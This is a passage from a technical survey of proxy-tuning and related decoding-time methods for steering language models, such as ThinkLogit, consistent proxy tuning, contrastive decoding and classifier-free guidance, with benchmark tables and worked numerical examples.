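Gap closed also depends on how well the directly tuned model performs with the prompt used. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions on GSM8K (also called GSM). When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning but gave no examples, the pretrained models consistently did better, by as much as 33 percent for Llama 3 70B. The tuned versions matched or beat them only when the prompt included examples.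 When the pretrained model does better, the gap to be closed is negative and the measure is meaningless.

### Reasoning models

Since 2025, much of the work on proxy-tuning has concerned reasoning models, which try approaches, check results and correct mistakes as they write long solutions. Reasoning is a harder test than chat because the target has to keep doing this over thousands of tokens. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) presents a version called ThinkLogit. The target was Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The expert was R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had been trained on 800,000 long solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and the anti-expert was the same small model before that training.

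The tests cover competition mathematics (AIME, AMC and the hardest problems in the MATH dataset), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and programming (LiveCodeBench). Each score is an average over eight attempts of up to 8,192 tokens. The directly tuned model in the table, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, is the fairest comparison because it was trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, as the expert was.

| Test (percent) | 1.5B expert alone | 32B untuned | 32B steered | 32B directly tuned | Gap closed |
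|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.2 | 14.6 | 22.5 | 45.8 | 25 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 35.0 | 41 |
| AMC 2023 | 51.2 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 76.9 | 25 |
| MATH, hardest level | 47.5 | 44.7 | 55.3 | 72.7 | 38 |
| GPQA Diamond | 28.9 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 55.6 | 26 |
| LiveCodeBench | 36.2 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 75.4 | 21 |

The steered model beat both the target and the expert on every test, although on AIME 2025 it was only 0.4 points ahead of the expert. On average, steering closed 30 percent of the gap. It closed 45 percent of the gap to s1.1-32B, a model trained less thoroughly, on only 1,000 examples. Training the expert further, on pairs of right and wrong solutions from itself and the target, raised the average score from 42.5 to 43.5. This extra training used only mathematics problems, and the programming score fell.

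A larger expert helped much more. With a 7B reasoning model as the expert, the steered model scored 35.8 on AIME 2024 and 69.9 on AMC, closing about two-thirds of the gap on both. Zhang and colleagues do not report the 7B model's own scores, so it is unclear how much better the combination is than the expert alone.

ThinkLogit also worked across model families, after the researchers matched each token in one vocabulary to the most similarly spelled token in the other. The 1.5B Qwen expert improved models from Meta, the Allen Institute for AI and LG on a set of 500 mathematics problems, in one case by 25.9 points. In an earlier draft, Zhang and colleagues reported a smaller gain for Llama 3.3 70B, whose AMC score rose from 53.8 to 55.8 with steering.

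In *RAST*, Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) applied the same formula to models trained by reinforcement learning instead of on worked solutions. They used Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, so their results show how the gap closed changes with the size of the pair and of the target. The table below gives the average gap closed over six mathematics tests, calculated from their scores.

| Small pair | 7B target | 14B target | 32B target |
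|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45% | 37% | 27% |
| 7B | – | 84% | 63% |
| 14B | – | – | 85% |

Proxy-tuning closes a smaller share of the gap as the target model gets larger relative to the small pair. Ouyang and colleagues note that the 1.5B pair's prompt did not match the one used in its training. This probably lowered the whole first row, but it does not explain why the figures fall from left to right. The 32B results are also close to ThinkLogit's, at about 30 percent with a 1.5B expert and two-thirds with a 7B one, even though the experts were trained differently. The trend also holds for Llama 2, where the shares are smaller at 70B than at 13B on arithmetic, multiple choice and code. The theory predicts this trend if a larger model can succeed with approaches that the small one cannot carry out.

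The large model contributes a good deal to these gains, unlike in the Llama 2 chat results. Replacing the untuned 32B model with the tuned 7B model would close only 30 percent of the gap, while steering closes 63 percent. With the tuned 14B model, the figures are 65 and 85 percent. These percentages are rough because the untuned models produced only one answer per problem, while the other models' scores were averaged over 32. The untuned 32B model's score of 3.3 percent on AIME 2024, for example, is one correct answer out of 30 problems.

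Ouyang and colleagues also improved Llama 3.1 70B with a pair of 8B models. Its score on GSM8K rose from 56.1 to 82.2 percent, but it gained less than five points on four harder tests. The researchers suggest the difference may be because the small model had been trained on GSM8K problems. Without a directly tuned 70B model for comparison, we can't tell how much of the gain from direct tuning this method recovered.

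Most of these targets were pretrained models, whereas commercial models have already been extensively tuned. Zhang and colleagues tested one case closer to this, using a small model with additional reinforcement learning to steer R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, already a reasoning model. Its score rose from 45.8 to 47.5 percent on AIME 2024 and from 35.0 to 37.9 percent on AIME 2025. With 30 problems and eight attempts at each, the AIME 2024 gain amounts to four more correct answers out of 240. Liu and colleagues also found a small gain, 2.3 points on questions about recent news, when they tested GPT-3.5, a closed chat model.

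### Is it only style?

The results may be uneven because proxy-tuning transfers style and format well but skill badly. The tokens it promotes most fit this explanation, since they occur in stock phrases and in setting up calculations. Liu and colleagues found that it changed the most likely token at between 13.5 percent of positions (on GSM) and 24.6 percent (on ToxiGen). The changes were most common near the start of an answer, where the tokens determine whether the model refuses, explains or works step by step. However, steering only the first few tokens was not enough, because the untuned model soon fell back into endless repetition.

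Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tested the role of style more directly. They took an untuned Llama 2 model and trained only its last layer, which turns the final activations into logits, to imitate the chat model. The resulting model can choose different words, but it still processes the question as the untuned model does. It recovered all of the chat model's improvement on toxicity and safety, 78 percent of it on TruthfulQA and 58 percent on GSM. Proxy-tuning also did best on toxicity and worst on arithmetic.

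In one of their examples, a shopper buys three kinds of pastry by the dozen. The untuned model added the three prices per dozen and ignored the quantities. The model with the retrained last layer multiplied each price by its quantity, as the chat model did, but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694. A change of style had led it to the right method, which is a reason not to treat style and skill as entirely separate. A model that writes out its working will solve more problems, even if its arithmetic is no better.

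Proxy-tuning does seem to transfer more than this. Chen and colleagues started from the same 13B scores on GSM as Liu and colleagues, 6.6 percent for the untuned model and 32.4 percent for the chat model. Retraining the last layer gave a score of 22.6 percent, and proxy-tuning gave 26.4 percent. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) found similar evidence with a newer pair of model families. A 1B pair raised Llama 3.1 8B from 55.3 to 76.6 percent on GSM8K. All the prompts contained five worked examples, so the untuned model had already seen the format, and the 1B expert scored only 51.9 percent on its own.

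Zhang and colleagues argue that ThinkLogit transfers real reasoning as well. They also got the target to write longer solutions by inserting "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, or by putting a long worked solution in the prompt. Accuracy with these methods was generally lower than with ThinkLogit and sometimes lower than with no intervention. The 7B expert's advantage over the 1.5B one also suggests that more than writing style carries over. Their count of reasoning behaviours is weaker evidence, because they identify the behaviours by words such as "but", "again" and "check", which a model could learn to use without reasoning any better.

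Ouyang and colleagues propose that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities the pretrained model already has. When they fed the tuned 32B model's solutions to the untuned model token by token, the untuned model's first choice matched the next token 95.2 percent of the time. The mismatches came mainly where the tuned model checked its work or changed course. Steering raised agreement only to 96.4 percent. The steered model scored similarly to the tuned one but still disagreed with it on about three-quarters as many tokens as the untuned model did, so closing most of the gap in scores does not mean that the two models behave alike.

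The evidence supports a narrower version of the style explanation. Proxy-tuning changes how a model goes about a task, which helps most when the model already has the knowledge and skill to do it that way. It recovers much less of the knowledge and skill that direct tuning adds, as with code. The failures Zhang and colleagues describe are consistent with this. In one geometry problem, the steered model set up the equations correctly but missed the idea needed to solve them. It derived the same condition in different words for more than 1,000 tokens, with frequent remarks such as "Wait, hold on", and then guessed.

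## When does the small models' correction fail, and what repairs it?

Proxy-tuning sometimes does worse than one of its own models running alone. In the code tests of Liu and colleagues, the small expert often beat the steered model. The steered model can also favor a wrong answer when the target and the expert both favor the right one. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer. The target's logit for the right answer is 1 higher than for the wrong one, and so is the expert's, so either model alone would choose the right answer 73 percent of the time. The anti-expert's logit for the right answer is 3 higher. The steered difference is then 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, and the probability of the right answer falls to 27 percent. Tuning lowered the confidence of an overconfident small model, and the same correction is too large for a target that was not overconfident.

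### Choosing the small model

*Improving Proxy Transfer via Intermediate Proxy Tuning* (2026) traces such failures to differences in what the models learned in pretraining. When these are large, the combination can do worse than either the target or the tuned small model alone. For people who tune a small model on their own device and can query the target only afterwards, the paper proposes using an intermediate model to guide the tuning in the target's place. In tests of language modelling, topic classification and question answering, this raised accuracy by up to 5 percent over ordinary proxy-tuning and lowered perplexity by up to 6 points.

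The quality of the small model also matters, according to *Prada* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025), which recommends a small but advanced one. Wang and colleagues steered the 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's original Llama with two different 7B pairs, both tuned on the same data. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the untuned target scored 60.7 percent. A pair from the target's own generation of models lowered this to 56.3, while a pair built on the newer Llama 2 raised it to 65.9, above the 61.1 from tuning the target directly. On programming problems the two pairs were about level. If similarity to the target were decisive, the older pair should have done better on the exam questions.

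### Training the expert for its role

Another possible cause is that the expert learns to answer questions by itself, while proxy-tuning uses it as one term in a sum. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *CPT*, change the training to match. In their method, Consistent Proxy Tuning (CPT), the training loss is computed from the combined logits

z = z_expert + w(z_target − z_anti-expert)

and training changes only the expert's weights. With w = 1, this is the formula that proxy-tuning uses to generate text. With w = 0, it is ordinary tuning of the small model.

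CPT trains the expert on the mistakes of the combined models rather than only its own. With the usual loss, the training signal for each logit is the predicted probability minus the correct one (1 for the right token and 0 for the rest). In ordinary tuning, the prediction is the expert's own, so the signal fades once the expert is right. In CPT, the prediction comes from all three models together, so in the example above, training would keep raising the expert's preference for the right answer until the combination also preferred it, which requires a difference of more than 2. Where the target is already right and confident, the expert gets little training signal.

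He et al. used Llama 2 7B to steer Llama 2 13B on six tasks: trivia, school science (ARC-Challenge), common sense, grammar (CoLA), paraphrases (MRPC) and news topics (AG-News). They tuned models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the original ones.

| Accuracy (percent) | 7B expert alone | 13B untuned | 13B proxy-tuned | 13B with CPT | 13B directly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
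| TriviaQA | 60.0 | 36.8 | 61.5 | 62.8 | 66.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 47.2 | 53.8 | 50.2 | 55.9 | 66.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 35.7 | 74.0 | 76.4 | 81.9 |
| CoLA | 81.5 | 70.9 | 79.2 | 82.3 | 84.7 |
| MRPC | 69.0 | 68.0 | 68.2 | 69.8 | 69.0 |
| AG-News | 90.2 | 64.2 | 90.3 | 90.9 | 90.7 |
| Average | 70.6 | 54.9 | 70.6 | 73.0 | 76.5 |

Ordinary proxy-tuning did no better on average than the 7B expert alone, so using the large model added nothing on average. CPT beat both the expert and the untuned target on every task and raised the average gap closed from 73 to 84 percent. Its gains on individual tasks are modest. On ARC-Challenge, where proxy-tuning had made the target worse, CPT recovered only about a sixth of the improvement from direct tuning. The percentages for that task are consistent with a 299-question test, on which CPT would have answered six more questions correctly than the untuned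 model.

Varying the weight w gives better evidence that consistency between training and use matters. When He and colleagues set the weight separately for each, accuracy was generally highest when the two values were close. On ARC-Challenge, training with a weight of 0.2 and then using 2.0 reduced accuracy to 32.1 percent, far below the untuned target model's.

### Fewer queries to the target

CPT needs the target's logits for every training example. The target doesn't change, so a program can store and reuse its logits, but the first pass through the data may still be expensive. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2025) replaces most of these queries with estimates from a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a function's value at a new point from its values at known points, usually giving nearby points more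 weight. It also calculates a variance for each prediction, which measures its uncertainty.

The procedure first selects varied training examples. For each text, it computes an embedding, which is a list of numbers representing the text, and the small untuned model's logits. It keeps an example only if both differ enough from those of every example already kept. It then queries the target model on the selected examples and fits a separate Gaussian process to each logit. During CPT training, it uses the Gaussian processes' estimates where their variance is low and queries the target where the variance exceeds a threshold.

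Xie and colleagues steered Alibaba's Qwen3-14B with Qwen3-8B on eleven classification and multiple-choice tests.

| Model or method | Average accuracy (percent) | Target queries in training (percent of CPT's) |
|---|---|---|
| 14B untuned | 84.9 | – |
| 8B directly tuned | 90.8 | – |
| 14B proxy-tuned | 84.0 | 0 |
| 14B with CPT | 91.8 | 100 |
| 14B, estimates from random examples | 91.3 | 6.9 |
| 14B, estimates from filtered examples | 92.1 | 1.6 |
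| 14B directly tuned | 92.6 | – |

The filtered version used 98.4 percent fewer queries with no loss of average accuracy. On the grammar test CoLA, for example, it queried the target on about 63 of 8,551 training examples. With Llama 2, the method used 1.38 percent of the queries and raised the 13B model's average from 55.9 to 86.9 percent, compared with 86.4 percent for CPT and 88.6 percent for direct tuning.

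In this comparison, ordinary proxy-tuning did worse on average than the untuned target, and on at least four of the eleven tests it also did worse than the tuned 8B model. On CoLA it scored 69.3 percent, while each of those models alone scored at least 84. The two models are different sizes from the same family, so these failures are further evidence that a closely related small model is not enough.

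The Gaussian process's contribution is less clear. On CoLA, the method still worked well when the estimates came from only two target queries. Xie and colleagues suggest that the estimates capture the general structure of the target's logits and that their errors make training more robust. But two examples can hardly show how the target would respond to thousands of sentences, so part of the benefit probably comes from a simpler effect on training. The large model also adds little in this case, since the steered system scored only 1.3 points higher than the directly tuned 8B model.

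The tests also suit the method unusually well. Each answer is a choice among a few options, so a training example needs only one set of logits from the target, whereas a worked solution of 1,000 tokens would need 1,000 sets. This reduction applies only to training, because the finished system still queries the target for every token it generates.

### Learning the offset directly

In CPT, the expert and anti-expert start as the same model, so the offset is initially zero and training shapes it to suit the target. Hiranandani, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models*, remove the anti-expert and train one small model to produce the offset directly. At each step, their Plugin method multiplies the target's probability for each token by the small model's probability and rescales the products to sum to one. This is equivalent to adding the small model's log-probabilities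 to the target's logits. As in CPT, training uses the combined prediction and leaves the target unchanged. Generation needs two models instead of three.

The method comes from research on classifiers trained with wrong labels. Hiranandani and colleagues treat the target as if it had learned from a corrupted version of the user's data, in which some correct tokens had been replaced by others. Fully undoing the corruption would require a matrix with one entry for every pair of tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000, that is 10 billion numbers for each context, too many to learn from a small dataset. They therefore assume the matrix is diagonal, which leaves one number per token, and use a small language model to predict these numbers from the context.

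This assumption is less restrictive than it seems, because a perfect logit offset also needs only one number per token. The practical limit is how well a small model can learn those numbers from the available data.

Hiranandani and colleagues also prove that the trained model's average loss approaches the best possible as the number of training tokens grows. The proof assumes, among other conditions, that the true correction belongs to the family of functions being fitted and that these functions are smooth. The number of training tokens must also be large relative to the fourth power of the vocabulary size, which is 10²⁰ for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, before other constants. The theorem therefore offers little assurance about the small datasets the method is meant for.

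The evidence for the method therefore comes from the experiments. One target model was Llama 3.1 8B, and the small model had a single layer. The tasks were to describe restaurants from lists of attributes (E2E), turn facts into sentences (WebNLG), write a sentence containing given words (CommonGen), and write product descriptions for Adidas. The scores below are ROUGE-L scores, which measure from 0 to 100 how much of a reference text's word sequence appears in the output.

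| ROUGE-L | Llama 3.1 8B | With three examples in the prompt | Small model alone | Average of both models' probabilities | Plugin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2E | 50.0 | 51.3 | 41.0 | 51.8 | 52.5 |
| WebNLG | 39.8 | 46.5 | 28.8 | 46.6 | 48.7 |
| CommonGen | 24.9 | 31.2 | 34.0 | 29.8 | 50.4 |
| Adidas | 14.9 | 14.1 | 17.5 | 15.6 | 17.6 |

Plugin scored highest on all four tasks, but it was far ahead of the alternatives only on CommonGen. On the Adidas descriptions, it barely beat the tiny model alone. Its advantage was clearer in a human evaluation, where three people compared 100 of its Adidas descriptions with those from the three-example prompt and chose Plugin's as closer to the real text in 81 percent of cases.

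Plugin can also be combined with better prompts. With GPT-2 XL as the target on E2E, automatic prompt optimisation scored 39.2, Plugin 42.1, and the two together 60.3. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on descriptions of infrastructure, then trained Plugin on descriptions of people. Plugin raised the share of output sentences about people from 18 to 71 percent.

With GPT-2 Medium as the target, Hiranandani and colleagues found that a one-layer Plugin model trained from scratch worked better than deeper ones, which overfitted the small dataset. Starting from a pretrained GPT-2 Small improved the results substantially. This suggests that proxy-tuning benefits from starting with a pretrained pair, but they did not compare Plugin with proxy-tuning. Their test scores depend mainly on wording and style, which proxy-tuning also transfers well. The researchers warn that reweighting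 tokens may not be enough for complex reasoning.

### Different vocabularies

The methods so far require models with the same vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues avoided this requirement by matching tokens by their spelling, which is only approximate. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* instead converts each model's predictions to bytes. A byte is one of 256 values that computers use to store text, and an English letter takes one byte. Models with different tokens can all predict the next byte.

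A program finds a byte's probability by adding up the probabilities of all the tokens that begin with it. Suppose a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5, "car" 0.2, "cart" 0.1 and "dog" 0.2. The probability that the first letter is "c" is then 0.8. After "ca", only the first three words are possible, so the next letter is "t" with a probability of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and "r" with a probability of 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375.

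Giving the model the unfinished text "ca" would produce a different result. Each word in a model's training text is normally split into tokens in only one way, so the model is rarely trained to continue from the middle of a token. For example, OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives " world" a probability of 3 percent after "Hello", but gives "ld" only 0.05 percent after "Hello wor" because its training text contained " world" as a single token.

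The program therefore keeps a tree of all the token sequences that could produce the text so far, including those whose last token extends beyond it. It discards sequences that the model's tokenizer, the code that splits text into tokens, would never produce. Usually only the last few tokens are uncertain, so the tree stays small. On English text, the byte-level version of OLMo 2 predicted about as well as the original, with 0.87 bits per character compared to 0.85.

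Once all three models predict bytes, the proxy-tuning formula applies without change. The researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B with the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 1B as the expert and its pretrained version as the anti-expert.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B untuned | OLMo 2 1B expert alone | Llama 3.1 8B steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (win rate) | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K (percent correct) | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
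| MMLU (percent correct) | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

On MMLU's exam questions, as on arithmetic, the steered model did much better than either the target or the expert. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares answers to open-ended instructions, it only tied with the 1B expert, so running the 8B model brought no measurable benefit. The MMLU gain is partly due to a weak starting point. Guessing would score 25 percent on its four-option questions, so the untuned model's errors probably came more often from not following the format than from lacking the knowledge. There was no directly tuned Llama for comparison, so we don't know how much of the gap between the untuned model and a directly tuned one was closed by steering.

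Byte-level steering must combine predictions four or five times as often as token-level steering, because an English token in these experiments averaged about 4.5 characters. It also requires the target's probabilities for the full vocabulary, since even unlikely tokens contribute to the sums, and exact details of how the target's tokenizer works.

### The cost of each token

An ordinary model makes one forward pass, a single run through its network, per generated token. Proxy-tuning makes three, one for each model. The computation in a pass is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so steering a 70B model with a pair of 7B models takes (70 + 7 + 7) / 70 = 1.2 times as much computation as running the 70B model alone. With a 13B target, the same pair more than doubles the computation.

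If the target runs on a company's server and the small models run on the user's computer, the network may take longer than the computation. Each token needs a round trip to send the target's logits to the user and the chosen token back. Suppose a target pass takes 20 milliseconds, a small-model pass 5 and a round trip 80. A 500-token answer then takes about 10 seconds without steering and 50 seconds with it, even if the small models run during the round trip.

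Speculative decoding reduces the number of round trips by having one model draft several tokens and the others check them together. Wang and colleagues have the target draft eight tokens and send them with their logits. The small models then compute their offsets for all eight in parallel. The program keeps the draft up to the first token that the correction changes, substitutes the corrected token and discards the rest. If the correction has a 20 percent chance of changing each token, roughly the rate that Liu and colleagues observed, each draft yields 4.2 tokens on average. The small expert could also write the draft, as in Mitchell and colleagues' experiments, and the target could score all eight tokens in one pass.

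| 500-token answer | Round trips | Target passes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1 | 500 | 10 s |
| Steering one token at a time | 500 | 500 | 50 s |
| Steering, target drafts eight tokens | 120 | 960 | 30 s |
| Steering, expert drafts eight tokens | 120 | 120 | 18 s |

The last two rows include 10 milliseconds for the small models to check a draft and use the same assumed acceptance rate for both kinds of draft. Drafting with the expert is faster because the target's passes can run in parallel, but the interface must return logits for user-supplied text.

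Wang and colleagues measured the delays with Qwen2.5-7B as the target and a 1.5B pair on a small computer with 32 gigabytes of memory.

| Milliseconds per token | Target alone | Steering one token at a time | Steering with drafts of eight | Steering entirely on the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 62 | 185 | 104 | 70 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 58 | 206 | 131 | 70 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 148 | 198 | 269 | 166 |

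Drafting saved more than a third of the time on code and arithmetic but made multiple-choice questions slower, probably because the answers are so short that most of each draft is wasted. When the small models also ran on the server, steering added only 8 to 18 milliseconds per token, so most of the delay came from the user's slower computer and the network. That arrangement requires the provider's cooperation, and the user has to upload the weights learned from private data. Wang and colleagues warn that the server might be able to reconstruct some of that data from the weights.

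Data transfer and API charges can grow too. The logits for a 100,000-token vocabulary take up 200 kilobytes at two bytes each, so a 500-token answer requires a 100-megabyte download. If the interface stores nothing between requests, the program also has to resend the whole text for each new token. With a 1,000-token prompt, generating 500 tokens one at a time means sending about 625,000 input tokens instead of 1,000. Using drafts of eight tokens would reduce this to about 150,000, and a provider that stores the repeated text may charge less for it.

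## Can the correction come without a tuned model?

Proxy-tuning computes its logit offset by comparing a small model before and after tuning. A user can skip the tuning by taking the offset from a weaker model, from a second run of the target with a different prompt, or from a fixed list of tokens to favour. These sources are easier to set up, but they give the user less control over what the offset contains.

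### Subtracting a weaker model

Large and small language models make similar mistakes, such as repeating themselves or drifting off topic, but small models make them more often. Contrastive decoding exploits this difference. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, scored each candidate for the next token by

log p_strong − log p_weak

and searched for the continuation with the highest total. The weak model acts as an anti-expert, and neither model needs any tuning.

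In one example, the text has already mentioned Honolulu and Hawaii. The strong model's most likely tokens repeat those names, while the correct continuation, "1961", has a probability of only 0.1. The difference in log-probabilities ranks "1961" above the repeated names, but it ranks the nonsensical token "NetMessage" higher still. The strong model gives that token a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹, and the weak one gives it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Both are practically zero, but their logarithms differ by 10.6, the largest difference for any token. The method also underrates easy tokens. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 99 percent, so the correct ending scores close to zero.

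Li and colleagues prevent both errors with a plausibility cutoff. A token remains a candidate only if its probability under the strong model is at least a tenth of the most likely token's. This removes "NetMessage", and after "unic" it leaves "orn" as the only choice. When they removed the cutoff, the score of GPT-2 XL's text fell from 0.92 to 0.01 on MAUVE, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely generated text resembles human text.

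The cutoff also reduces the number of token probabilities a user needs from the closed model. Probabilities add up to one, so if the top token has a probability above one third, at most 20 tokens, including the top one, can have at least a tenth of that probability. An interface that returns the 20 most likely tokens would then show every token that passes the cutoff, and the user can compute all the weak model's scores locally.

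The original tests used GPT-2 XL and OPT-13B, a pretrained model from Meta, with the smallest model of each family as the weak one. Each system read the first 32 words of a news article, Wikipedia page or story and wrote another 256 tokens. Human raters preferred contrastive decoding 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling for coherence, and 1.4 times as often for fluency. Nucleus sampling is a standard method that samples from the most likely tokens. But in summarisation, where even a small model's most likely output is good, subtracting a small summariser gave worse results than ordinary search. The method works only when the weak model has faults that the strong one shares.

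### Does the contrast improve reasoning?

Contrastive decoding in its original form discards the strong model's own preferences, apart from the cutoff. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, kept them and added the contrast as an offset:

z = z_target + α(z_target − z_weak)

This is the *DExperts* formula with the target also serving as the expert. The formula depends less on the cutoff at low strengths. With α = 0.5, the log-probability of "NetMessage" in the earlier example would rise by 5.3, from −19.6 to −14.3, still far below the −2.3 that "1961" has before any offset. O'Brien and Lewis kept the cutoff but found that its exact value mattered little for strengths below 1.

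Their target was the untuned 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's original Llama, and the weak model was a 1.5-billion-parameter version trained on the same data. The table gives results at α = 0.5. The first four tests are word problems, MATH contains competition problems, the next two require common sense, and TriviaQA tests factual recall.

| Test (percent correct) | 65B alone | 65B with contrast |
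|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 51.0 | 56.8 |
| AQuA | 33.3 | 36.9 |
| ASDiv | 67.2 | 71.9 |
| SVAMP | 69.1 | 67.8 |
| MATH | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.5 | 77.1 |
| StrategyQA | 69.5 | 71.5 |
| TriviaQA | 72.2 | 69.9 |

The contrast helped on most word problems but not on MATH, which was probably too hard for the target model. It also did not consistently improve results on GSM8K when the examples in the prompt left out the working. O'Brien and Lewis found that the contrast reduced copying from the question, which may explain part of the gain. It did not improve calculation, and accuracy on bare sums fell from 58.4 to 57.6 percent.

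Both the contrast strength, α, and the weak model must be chosen carefully. At α = 1, the 65B model's score on GSM8K dropped to 44.6 percent, well below its score without contrast. Replacing the 1.5B weak model with a fully trained 7B one gave 49.9 percent, which was also below the score without contrast. When O'Brien and Lewis instead used a copy of the 7B model from a tenth of the way through its training, it worked well, and the score was 57.0 percent. Subtracting a capable model probably removes useful skills along with the mistakes.

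The extra computation is only about 3 percent for this pair. But most of these experiments used untuned models that could solve only half of GSM8K, and O'Brien and Lewis leave open whether larger, tuned models would benefit. The decoding survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) still cites their 2023 result when it lists contrastive decoding as a way to improve reasoning.

Contrastive decoding also gives users little choice of direction, because the offset favours whatever the large model does better than the small one. Users can't direct it towards politeness or a particular format. Another way to get a weak model is to damage the target itself. *Distillation Contrastive Decoding* (2024) does this with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, or by storing the weights at lower precision, and it also puts contrasting examples of reasoning in the prompt. An outsider can't damage a closed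 model in these ways, but can give it a bad prompt. O'Brien and Lewis showed the 65B model worked examples with wrong reasoning and subtracted the resulting logits. Accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 51.0 to 52.0 percent. The bad examples didn't weaken the model enough, since it still solved 41.3 percent of the problems with them.

### Running the target with two prompts

Contrasting prompts is more useful when they differ in the very thing that the user wants to strengthen. The target runs once with an instruction, persona or document and once without it, and the program amplifies the difference:

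z = z_with + α(z_with − z_without)

In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) apply this to documents and call it context-aware decoding. They gave a Llama model a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, then asked how many World Cups Argentina had won. The model still answered "Two", in line with its older training data. The invented logits below show how the correction works.

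| | Two | Three | One |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits with the document | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Logits without the document | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Difference | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Steered logits at α = 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Probability without the document | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Probability with the document | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Probability after steering | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.06 |

Including the document shifts the model towards "Three", but not far enough to overcome what it learned in training. The formula adds the same shift again.

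Classifier-free guidance, which Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, adapted from image generation, uses the same arithmetic with a different starting point:

z = z_without + γ(z_with − z_without)

Here γ equals 1 + α. The prompt has no effect at γ = 0, its ordinary effect at γ = 1, and a stronger effect above 1. Users can also steer the output away from something by replacing the empty prompt with a negative prompt that describes it.

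Bayes' rule gives a more exact account of how this differs from simply including the instruction. For a continuation w and a prompt c,

p(w | c) / p(w) = p(c | w) / p(c)

The left side is the ratio that the formula amplifies. The right side measures how strongly the continuation suggests that this prompt came before it. An enthusiastic reply, for example, is good evidence of an instruction to be enthusiastic. Ordinary prompting multiplies each continuation's probability by this ratio once. At γ = 1.5, the program raises the ratio to the power of 1.5 before multiplying, as if the evidence counted one and a half times.

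Sanchez and colleagues give such an example with GPT4All, an open chat model. They instructed it to respond enthusiastically and asked about the Cambridge Analytica scandal. With ordinary prompting it gave a neutral summary, but at γ = 5 its answer began "Oh my goodness! What a scandal!" In a blind comparison that used negative prompts, people preferred the guided answers 75 percent of the time.

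Because the same model produces both sets of logits, the user needs no second model and doesn't have to match vocabularies, and no small model's weaknesses can distort the correction. But the program needs the target model's probabilities under both prompts for every token it generates, which roughly doubles the computation. It appends each chosen token to both texts so that the two runs score continuations of the same answer. If an interface returns only a short list of the most likely tokens, a token may appear in the list with the document but not in the list without it. Its probability without the document is then unknown, but it can't exceed the lowest probability on that list.

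Like other corrections with a strength above 1, guidance also normalises at each token, which only approximates the same correction for whole answers.

### How much does the second prompt add?

Shi and colleagues tested context-aware decoding on NQ-Swap, which pairs questions with documents in which researchers have replaced the correct answer with another name. A model that follows the document gives the replacement. The original set, NQ, has unaltered documents. In MemoTrap, the model must complete a proverb with an unusual word, as in "Better late than early". The table shows results at α = 1 for an untuned model and an instruction-tuned one.

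| Exact match (percent) | Llama 30B | With contrast | FLAN-T5 11B | With contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | 9.6 | 37.7 | 73.0 | 77.1 |
| NQ | 23.8 | 34.0 | 85.5 | 82.5 |
| MemoTrap | 25.8 | 50.6 | 82.0 | 88.7 |

The untuned model improved a lot, but it had mostly failed to use the document before. FLAN-T5 improved by only four points on altered documents and got worse on unaltered ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to FLAN-T5's training, which had included the NQ questions.

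The results for classifier-free guidance are also uneven. At a guidance strength of γ = 1.5, Sanchez and colleagues raised the 65B Llama from 79.1 to 84.0 percent on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, but lowered it from 73.3 to 71.8 percent on TriviaQA. They estimate that guidance helps about as much as doubling a model's size. Since it also doubles the computation, it is most attractive when switching to a larger model isn't possible. Higher strengths eventually reduced accuracy on arithmetic problems, even though more of the answers had a valid format.

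The most recent evidence is in *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026), which covers six instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Context-aware decoding raised their scores by an average of 7.8 points on passages that contradicted what the models had memorised. On ordinary passages it lowered scores by 2.1 points, and by 7.7 points when applied at twice the strength.

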